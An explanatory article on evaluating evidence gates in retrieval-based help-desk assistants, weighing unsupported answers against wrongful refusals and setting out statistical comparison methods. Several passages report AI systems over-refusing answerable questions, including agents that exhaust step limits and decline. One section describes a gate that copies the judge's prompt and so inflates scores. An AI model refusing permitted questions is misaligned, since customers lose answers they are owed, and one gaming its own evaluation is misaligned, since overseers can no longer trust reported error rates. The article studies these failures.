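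Julka presents the gate as a way to certify a small group of answers, with the rest going to ordinary handling or human review. This use is reasonable, but if the gate were the only route to an answer, more than nine in ten customers would not get one. The study also measured whether answers were correct, so a correct but unsupported answer counted in the gate's favour.

Agreement between samples is a particularly weak check for over-grounding. In the same six sets, all five samples gave the same answer in 141 of the 339 wrong answers (42 percent). One question was which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion honours. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search kept returning material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and all five samples gave his name.

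Zhou, Huang and colleagues found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that agreement between repeated answers is least reliable when the evidence is missing. They sampled 16 answers per question from small open models and used the share that agreed as a measure of confidence. They then calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of English questions, the score was 0.026 when one of ten passages supported the answer and 0.192 when none did, which is the case a gate has to catch.

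### Making the assistant read before it answers

A gate can also check what an agent has done. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) studied agents that search, see short extracts from the results, and can then open the full passages. Some answered from the extracts alone. Their gate, READ-GATE, rejects any answer an agent gives before opening a passage and prompts the agent to read one first.

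They compared this with a stricter instruction. The original instruction told the agent to read before answering unless an extract contained the exact answer, and the stricter version removed that exception. These are the results for GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting, with 1,000 questions from each set:

| Question set | Measure | Original instruction | Stricter instruction | READ-GATE |
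|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answered without reading | 21.8% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| | Correct | 79.6% | 79.6% | 82.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answered without reading | 26.4% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
| | Correct | 64.4% | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| MuSiQue | Answered without reading | 65.5% | 48.1% | 3.8% |
| | Correct | 34.2% | 37.4% | 43.6% |

The agent often ignored the stricter instruction, while the gate made it read almost every time and raised accuracy on all three sets. At the medium reasoning setting, the agent already read more reliably, and the gate did not raise accuracy on any set. On 100 questions from each, accuracy was unchanged on HotpotQA but fell from 90 to 83 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 74 to 70 percent on MuSiQue.

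The loss on 2WikiMultiHopQA came from refusals and unfinished answers. The agent was limited to ten steps, and it reached that limit on 35 percent of questions with the gate, compared with 15 percent without it. In all eight cases where the gate led the agent to lose a correct answer, the agent ran out of steps and then declined or gave only a partial answer. A team that adds a gate should therefore check how often the agent reaches its step limit, because an agent can over-refuse even when no check has found the evidence insufficient.

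Roh and Han also tried stricter versions of READ-GATE on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. One also blocked answers whose key names appeared only in the extracts. Another blocked answers when the passages the agent had read mentioned too few of the names in the question, and a third added a check on the answer's format. Accuracy ranged from 81 to 85 percent on HotpotQA and from 64 to 67 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 82 and 64 percent for READ-GATE alone. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. The two strictest versions intervened more than twice per question on average, which added a lot of work for no clear gain.

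The way a gate intervenes can also affect whether the agent answers. In another version, the software added the text of the top passage to the conversation without making the agent ask for it. On HotpotQA, the agent got 53 questions right with READ-GATE but wrong with this version. For 21 of them, it never gave an answer and instead replied with something like thanks for the extra context and an offer to look again.

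These results are of little use for measuring over-grounding, because the questions should be answerable from the documents and an agent can satisfy READ-GATE by opening any passage. The help-desk assistant could read the whole monthly page and still apply that page's 14-day rule to annual plans. Many of the errors the gate is meant to prevent also look more like guesses than over-grounding. Of 980 wrong answers that agents gave without reading, 58.5 percent named something that did not appear in the retrieved text.

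### When a refusal is correct only under one rule

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested an instruction-based gate on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt told the model to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply that it did not have enough information. Fasolino ran each condition 147 times at a temperature of 0.1.

| Condition | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
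| Passages from a normal search | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| True but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |
| No passages, answering from memory | 83.7% | 0% |

When given off-topic passages, the model declined every time, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. The comparison isn't exact, because the model couldn't be told to answer only from the passages when it had none, but the pattern is still very clear. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but declined when given search results that didn't contain the answer.

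The 147 refusals count as over-refusals only if the system may answer from memory as well as from the documents. If answers must come from the documents, all 147 were proper and the instruction worked as intended. Zhou, Huang and colleagues allow answers from memory. In their example, a model can give the end date of the 2022 Winter Olympics from memory but receives only a passage about a bobsleigh event, and they count "I don't know" as over-refusal. A team that borrows a published over-refusal rate should check which rule the rate was measured under.

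The 147 runs behind the perfect score used only 37 different questions. If every run of a question gives the same result, the score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8 percent for similar questions. Off-topic passages are also a much easier test than near misses such as the monthly page.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that teaching models to say "I don't know" to questions they had got wrong made over-refusal worse, while training them on a mixture of supporting and irrelevant passages reduced it. Better refusals did not always bring better accuracy, so a team should measure the two separately.

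### Tests that score answers and refusals together

A useful test of refusals includes questions of both kinds. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *PAGE-RAG*, wrote 182 questions that two books answer and 24 that they don't. Their system decides explicitly whether the evidence is sufficient before it answers. They compared it with three others, and with a version of itself that lacked this constraint. Here are the results for both books together, using the more lenient of the paper's two grading standards:

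| System | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| PAGE-RAG | 90.1% | 24 of 24 |
| PAGE-RAG without the evidence constraint | 95.1% | 4 of 24 |
| Plain passage search (BDR-RAG) | 87.9% | 8 of 24 |
| LightRAG | 83.5% | 21 of 24 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 68.7% | 20 of 24 |

In the first two rows, removing the constraint gained about nine correct answers and lost 20 proper refusals, which is the usual trade-off. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the version that answers almost everything. Both books are well known (one is *One Hundred Years of Solitude*), so some of the extra correct answers may have come from the model's memory.

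The other rows show that a system can be more accurate on answerable questions without getting worse at refusals. PAGE-RAG beat plain passage search on both, as a system with a better score should. But Chen and colleagues designed both the system and the book questions, and 24 refusals out of 24 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12 percent.

To rank systems with a single number, the group takes the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is low if either rate is low:

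score = 2 × accuracy × refusal rate / (accuracy + refusal rate)

PAGE-RAG scores 94.8 with the constraint and 28.4 without it. The formula weights the two rates equally, which works for comparing systems but may not suit a particular help desk. A test suite in which half the questions are unanswerable, like Xie and colleagues', has a similar problem, because a help desk's customers may mostly ask about things its pages cover.

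### When a strict gate is worth its refusals

The case for a strict gate is strongest where a wrong answer does far more harm than a refusal. Suppose an over-grounded answer costs c times as much as an over-refusal, and q is the probability that the evidence is sufficient. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c, and declining has an expected cost of q. The system should therefore answer only if:

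q > c / (1 + c)

If an over-grounded answer and a needless refusal are equally bad, the system should answer whenever the evidence is more likely sufficient than not. If an over-grounded answer is 19 times as bad, as it might be for the dose of a medicine, the system should answer only when the evidence is more than 95 percent likely to be sufficient. A refusal also does less harm when a person is available to take over, which favours a stricter gate.

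The case against the constraint is strongest where the documents answer nearly every question. If Chen and colleagues' rates carry over, then in 1,000 questions of which 1 percent lack sufficient evidence, the constraint would prevent about 8 unsupported answers and lose about 50 correct ones. It would be worth having only if an unsupported answer was at least six times as bad as a lost correct one. If 20 percent of the questions lacked evidence, it would prevent about 167 unsupported answers and lose about 40 correct ones, and most teams would want it.

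Over-refusal can also do harm that these calculations and the assistant's own error rate leave out. A customer who gets no answer may ask a general chatbot that has never seen the company's policy, or may stop using the assistant.

Some systems have a third option besides a full answer or a refusal. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to quote its evidence when it judges the passages sufficient. If it judges them insufficient, it may answer from memory, with a clear warning that the passages don't support the answer. The training rewards the model for judging sufficiency correctly but gives no credit for an answer from memory, even when that answer is correct.

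This means a mistaken refusal does less harm when the question is about general knowledge, because the reader still gets a probable answer and knows how far to trust it. It would help much less with a question about a private refund policy, where the model could only guess and some customers would remember the guess but forget the warning.

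## Comparing the old and new gate on the same cases

Suppose the help desk has built a stricter gate and wants to know whether to switch. The team needs to run both gates on the same cases and look at every case where the outcomes differ. Comparing the new gate's score with the old gate's score from last month isn't enough, because the help pages, the model or the test questions may have changed since then.

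### Counterfactual re-baselining

"Counterfactual re-baselining" is a working name, not a standard term, for finding the outcome of each test case under the old and new gates with everything else fixed, then resetting the expected outcomes based on that evidence. The nearest established term is counterfactual evaluation. Manning's *Counterfactual evaluations*, a chapter of a technical book, describes this as using data to work out what could have happened if an AI model had made a different decision, which here means a different decision by the gate.

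A case is one wording of one question with one set of documents. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the questions, wordings, documents, model version and every setting except the gate.
2. Run every case under both gates.
3. Count the outcomes that changed in each direction, separately for cases with sufficient and insufficient evidence.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the new gate's output check the expected outcomes against the documents.
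5. Score both gates against the checked outcomes.

Freezing the documents means saving a copy of the help pages, and of the search index if the test includes live search. The model version is harder to freeze, because providers retire old versions of hosted models. If the provider retires the team's version before the comparison, the team should run both gates on the new one. Otherwise it would be measuring two changes at once, and changing the model can have a large effect.

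Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain. Depending on the models and the question set, 12 to 24 percent of questions met that standard.

### Stored drafts or fresh runs

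If both gates only filter finished drafts, the team can generate drafts with no gate, store them with their passages, and apply both gates to the same drafts. Any difference in outcome then comes from the gates.

If each gate is tested on fresh runs, the outcomes can differ by chance alone. Suppose the assistant drafts the 14-day answer on 30 percent of runs and neither gate catches it. One fresh run under each gate will then give different outcomes 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Testing both gates on the same stored drafts prevents these chance differences.

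The drafts have to come from ungated runs, because otherwise the team can't test the new gate on drafts the old gate blocked. If a gate relies on a model's verdict, the team should apply it to each draft several times, because the verdict may vary. The team can also use stored drafts to test a threshold on the search score, as long as it stores the score too.

Recorded answers don't work for comparing the two gates if the new gate alters the search or the prompt. An added instruction changes what the model writes, and a gate that sends an agent back to read more changes what the agent has read. They also don't work if the new gate rejects a draft and asks for another, because the second attempt isn't in the record.

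Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a way to combine the two methods. Their software records each step of an agent's run, then replays some steps from the record and runs the others live with new code. They tried it on six incidents, including one in which a trading agent read a sum of money as a number of shares. A test that replayed every step gave the same result for the faulty code, the repaired code and a harmless edit, because the new code never ran. When they replayed only the first model call and ran the rest live, the test failed the faulty code and passed the other two in all six incidents. Chawla and Koul simulated the model calls and wrote the incidents and tests themselves, so the results show that the mechanism works but are weak evidence of how many faults it would catch in practice.

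A team at the help desk testing a new instruction for the model that writes the answers could replay the recorded searches and run only the writing live. If the same model also plans the searches, the team has to run both live, because the instruction may change what the model searches for.

The team should interleave fresh runs of the two gates in random order. If it ran the old gate on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, it would attribute the effects of any change the provider made overnight to the gate. Xu and Wu tested their three models one after another between 30 July and 13 August 2026, so they can't fully rule out an effect of this kind. Running the old gate twice is also useful because it shows how many outcomes change when nothing else has.

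### Which outcomes changed

Suppose the suite has 400 cases, half with sufficient evidence and half without, and each gets one run under each gate. Over-grounding falls from 12 to 3 percent, and over-refusal rises from 4 to 11 percent. In total, errors drop from 32 to 28, or from 8 to 7 percent of cases, which looks like a small gain. The changes behind it are much larger:

| | Right under both | Wrong under old gate only | Wrong under new gate only | Wrong under both |
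|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insufficient evidence** (200 cases) | 175 | 19 | 1 | 5 |
| **Sufficient evidence** (200 cases) | 177 | 1 | 15 | 7 |

The number of errors changed by four, but 36 outcomes changed. If the new gate were the old one with a higher threshold, applied to the same drafts and scores, both cells that contain a 1 would contain 0, because a higher threshold can only turn answers into refusals. In that case, any other number would indicate a mistake in the replay. A gate that uses a different check can also turn refusals into answers.

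In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define a negative flip as a case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. Two copies of the same classifier, trained from different random starting points, were both right 78.3 percent of the time but gave different results on 10.4 percent of the images.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same pattern in language models that had been compressed to use fewer computing resources. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong. The gains and losses roughly balanced because a model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of them. In Llama 2 70B, one compression method changed 13.2 percent of the wrong answers and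 5.0 percent of the right ones.

Rewriting a prompt can have a similar effect, which matters when a gate is an instruction. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise the prompts of two smaller models. On 49 legal questions, each model's score changed by one question, but 17 outcomes changed for one model and 13 for the other. Some of these changes may be variation between runs, even though the models ran at temperature 0.

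### Resetting the expected outcomes

Software teams often store a program's current output as the expected output and, after a deliberate change, accept the new output as the new baseline. That makes sense for something like a page layout, where a developer can see that the new version is what was intended. With a gate, it turns every over-refusal into a pass. In the example, suppose the team accepts the new gate's outputs and later builds a third gate that gets all 400 cases right:

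| | Failures judged by the evidence | Failures judged by the accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old gate | 32 | 36 |
| New gate | 28 | 0 |
| Third gate | 0 | 28 |

The new gate now has a perfect score, and the third gate appears to have broken 28 cases. In fact, the third gate correctly answers 22 of these questions and correctly declines the other 6. A team that trusted this baseline would probably reject the best of the three gates.

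An expected outcome should depend only on the question and the documents. If the test page gives annual plans a 30-day refund window, the expected outcome is an answer with either gate, so few expected outcomes should change when the gate does. Good reasons to change one include an edit to the page, a mistake in the original label, or a change in the team's rule for what counts as sufficient.

The person who checks the labels should see the question and documents but neither gate's output. Someone who knows the new gate declined a question may look harder for a gap in the documents, and most documents have one. The check should also include cases where the gates agreed. If the team rechecked only the new gate's 22 over-refusals, every label they corrected would improve that gate's score. Whenever a label changes, the team should rescore both gates.

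*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping test cases under version control alongside the prompts they test. A note of who changed an expected outcome and why lets a later reader tell a correction from a change made to get a test to pass.

### Testing whether the change is more than chance

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for comparing two proportions measured on the same cases. Cases with the same outcome under both gates don't help to show which gate is better, so the test uses only the ones that changed. If the gates were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of cases that got worse and c the number that got better. The probability of at least b getting worse by chance is:

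p = [C(b + c, b) + C(b + c, b + 1) + … + C(b + c, b + c)] / 2^(b + c)

Among the cases with sufficient evidence, 15 got worse and 1 got better, so p is 17/65,536, or about 0.0003. The rise in over-refusal is therefore very unlikely to be chance. The same calculation for the drop in over-grounding, with 19 better and 1 worse, gives a p of about 0.00002.

If the team tested all 400 cases together, it would miss both changes. Overall, 20 cases got better and 16 got worse, and a split at least that favourable to the new gate happens by chance 31 percent of the time. The team should therefore test the two kinds of case separately.

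Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use this exact, one-sided form of the test to find out whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it less accurate. The group, all at Amazon, ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six sets. They first made four changes that in theory should have no effect, such as repeating the same command or using a different graphics chip. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of outcomes flipped anyway, and the test flagged none of the four. They then tried methods that save memory or computation by storing numbers less precisely. Here are three of the comparisons:

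| Change | Got worse | Got better | Outcomes that flipped | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command repeated | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| 8-bit version of the model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored context | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |

The last two changes flipped almost the same share of outcomes, but only one lowered the model's accuracy, by 0.8 percentage points. Kübler and colleagues therefore object to Dutta and colleagues' proposal to judge a change by its flip rate. Their objection seems right for deciding whether a system has got worse. The flips are still worth reading, since they show which customers a new gate would affect.

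When the group repeated the command, all but three of the 331 flips were in a set of hard mathematics problems, probably because their long solutions contain more near-ties.

Comparing the gates case by case also makes the test more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the two scores as independent would typically overstate the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. A team that treated them as independent could dismiss a real rise in over-refusal as noise.

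### When each case has many runs

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), which compares software-repair agents, notes that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't show how much a repeated run would differ. One run per case is still enough to test for a change in the average failure rate, because if the gates are equally good, chance flips cases in both directions equally often. But it doesn't reliably show which cases changed. Xu and Wu cite a study of small open models in which single runs missed 42 percent of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25 percent of those that hadn't.

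More runs solve that problem, but then McNemar's test no longer applies directly. Kübler and colleagues warn against treating reruns as independent cases. Suppose 6 cases got worse and 3 got better, which gives a p of 0.25. If the team reran everything ten times at temperature 0 and got identical results, it could count 60 changes against 30 and get a p of about 0.001 without having learned anything new.

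Their alternative is to average the runs first, so that each question contributes a single difference:

dᵢ = failure rate of question i under the new gate − its failure rate under the old gate

If the gates were equally good, swapping their labels for any question would make no systematic difference. The computer therefore reverses the sign of each dᵢ at random, recalculates the mean, and repeats this m times. If s of the shuffled means are at least as high as the observed mean, then p = (s + 1)/(m + 1).

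The group tried this on GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, with 24 runs of each question from one mathematics set and one science set. The test did not flag an identical rerun, but it flagged a version whose context had been cut to 32,000 tokens, a change that lowered accuracy by 7.0 points.

To get an interval around the mean difference, the team can resample whole questions or pages, as it did for a single failure rate, keeping both gates' results for each one together.

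With enough runs, a team can also tell which questions had different results. Xu and Wu made nine comparisons between models, and in each one accuracy reliably rose on some questions and fell on others. Accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, with 17 percent of the problems improving and 6 percent getting worse. To check that these weren't false alarms, Xu and Wu shuffled the model labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. In at least 95 percent of the shuffles, it found no changed questions.

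Running every question fifty times under both gates takes a lot of compute, and testing only the questions that are likely to flip would reduce it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for easily computed signals that would identify such questions, such as the model's confidence, and found none that worked universally. Kübler and colleagues had some success with a different method. They ran a large question set ten times with a little randomness and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This removed nearly half of the set but kept 86 to 89 percent of the flips that two kinds of compression caused.

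Dropping the most reliable questions is risky when testing a gate. Compression disturbs a model slightly, so it mostly affects borderline questions, but a new gate can refuse a question that the old system answered properly every time, for instance because the gate requires a word that the page doesn't use. A team that dropped those questions would miss these refusals.

### A limit on lost answers

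A team can't judge whether a new gate is acceptable from a p-value alone. A serious rise in over-refusal may not be statistically significant in a small suite, and even a trivial rise will be significant in a very large one. Before seeing the results, the team also needs to decide how many correct answers it is willing to lose.

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, builds such a limit into the choice of threshold. The system answers multiple-choice questions about images. Its gate can replace the model's answer with "none of the above", but can't change it in any other way. Zhang sets the highest threshold that keeps within the limit on one group of questions, then measures the result on another group, which includes 5,626 answerable questions:

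| Gate | Correct answers lost | Unanswerable questions properly declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.6% |
| Limit of zero | 0 | 61.9% |
| Limit of 0.5% | 8 | 74.1% |
| Same score, default threshold | 298 | 92.2% |

The score is the same in the last three rows, so the difference between 8 and 298 lost answers comes entirely from the threshold. Zhang then tested new images without changing any settings. Neither of the limited gates lost a correct answer in 912 tests, which consisted of 228 answerable questions with their options in four different orders. With only 228 distinct questions, the result is compatible with losses on up to about 1.3 percent of similar questions. The system also doesn't retrieve documents, so a help desk can use the method but not the figures.

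Zhang counts lost answers without subtracting newly correct ones. A rival method, which retrained the model, lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but it lost 62 correct answers and gained 41 others. People who rely on a system notice when they lose a correct answer, and a gain on another question doesn't make up for it.

If the help desk had set a limit of 2 percent on lost correct answers, the new gate would clearly have failed, since it lost 15 in 200 cases. Even if a gate lost none, the team would need to test it on about 150 separate answerable questions to be 95 percent confident that the true loss was below 2 percent.

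### What the change means for customers

Half of the cases in the suite have sufficient evidence. Suppose the help pages answer 90 percent of customers' questions. The same rates then give these results for 1,000 questions:

| | Old gate | New gate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers, from 100 questions without sufficient evidence | 12 | 3 | −9 |
| Wrongful refusals, from 900 questions with sufficient evidence | 36 | 99 | +63 |
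| All errors | 48 | 102 | +54 |

The error rate in the suite fell from 8 to 7 percent, but the rate customers experience would more than double, from 4.8 to 10.2 percent. The new gate would be worth having only if an unsupported answer did more than seven times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

To find the mix at which the two gates make equally many errors, let a be the share of questions with sufficient evidence:

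0.07 × a = 0.09 × (1 − a), so a = 0.09/0.16, or about 56 percent

The new gate makes fewer errors than the old one below that share and more above it. The suite's share was 50 percent, so its design alone was enough to favour the new gate.

These figures are rough because there are only 200 cases of each kind. The 95 percent intervals are about 5 to 13 fewer unsupported answers and about 29 to 97 more wrongful refusals. The figures also assume that each kind of case resembles the matching kind of customer question. A suite built from near misses probably has harder unanswerable questions than customers ask. If so, the new gate would prevent fewer than nine unsupported answers.

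### Why production logs don't show the problem

In the example of 1,000 questions, the new gate makes 9 more proper refusals than the old one and 63 more wrongful ones. Once the new gate is live, the log would show 804 answers instead of 876, and 196 refusals instead of 124. If people checked the answers, they would find that the unsupported share had dropped from 1.4 to 0.4 percent. The team could then easily mistake all 72 extra refusals for unsupported answers that the new gate had stopped.

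Checking the log can't correct this impression, because a blocked question leaves no answer to judge. If the gate acts before the model writes, no draft exists. If it acts during a search, the log may also lack passages that a longer search would have found. *AgentAssay* proposes saving money by running some checks on recorded production runs instead of new ones. This works for what the system did, but the recordings don't contain the answers that the gate prevented.

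Complaints and repeated questions give some indication, though many customers who get a refusal leave. Statistical methods that reweight logged decisions don't help much either, because they need comparable questions that the system sometimes answered and sometimes declined, and a fixed gate always treats a given score the same way.

The most direct remedy is to run a second copy of the system, without its gate, in the background on a random sample of live questions. This copy searches and writes a draft, but customers see only the normal reply. People then judge whether the passages it found were sufficient and whether they support the draft.

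Both judgements are useful. If the gate refused a question that had sufficient passages but the draft answer was wrong, lifting the gate wouldn't have helped that customer, and the team should first work on how the model reads the passages.

The software should choose the sample before the gate decides, so that it includes both answered and declined questions. The team can also use this sample to work out what share of real questions has sufficient evidence, which it needs for the calculation above. If declined questions are scarce, the team can sample them more heavily and weight the results to correct for this. The background copy must be able only to write drafts, since an ungated assistant with access to payments could issue a refund that nobody approved. The team should remove customers' personal details and save the passages with each draft, because the pages may change before anyone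 reads it.

The team will also need these ungated drafts to compare filters the next time it changes the gate. A few hundred, collected over several weeks, would make a more realistic test than cases the team invented.

### Why some cases should stay out of sight

Teams usually compare more than two gates. They adjust the threshold or reword an instruction, rerun the suite, and keep whichever version scores best. After enough rounds, the winning gate fits the suite's questions better than it fits customers' questions in general.

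Luck also makes the best-scoring gate look better than it is, even if nobody studies the individual cases, just as it exaggerates the failure rate of the worst wording. If ten gates all had a true error rate of 8 percent and the team tested each on its own 200 cases, the lowest measured rate would be about 5 percent on average. Testing all ten on the same cases reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

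Mitra and Mahmud found that, in 17 runs that ended with a revised prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the questions used to choose the prompt and by 5.2 points on questions kept back. Accuracy on the questions used to choose the prompt rose in twelve of the runs, but in three of those twelve it fell on the questions kept back. In a separate check, accuracy on the test questions was 95.3 percent when the optimiser could see them and 73.4 percent when it couldn't.

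The team therefore needs a held-out suite, a second set of cases that nobody looks at while adjusting the gate. All wordings of a question should go into the same suite, along with other questions that depend on the same page. Otherwise, the team could tune the gate on one wording of the annual-plan question and then test it on another.

The two suites can differ in size. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends sets of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change, and notes that its own small suites can't estimate how reliable a system will be in production. The held-out suite can be larger because the team runs it only when ready to make a decision.

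The judge's instructions should also be kept out of the gate. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) tested a report-writing system that filtered its sentences with the same prompt that the automatic evaluation used to check citations. Its score for citation support rose by 18 to 20 percent. A help desk could accidentally raise its own score this way if it used one prompt for both its gate and its judge. The gate would remove the answers that the judge would flag and let through those that the judge wrongly accepts. The measured over-grounding rate could fall close to zero while customers still got unsupported answers. Using a different prompt for the judge helps, but people should also label some of the held-out answers.

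If the new gate fails the held-out suite and the team fixes the gate by studying those failures, the cases have become part of the tuning suite, and passing them on a second run is much weaker evidence that the gate works. For its next decision, the team needs new cases, which it can draw from recent ungated samples.
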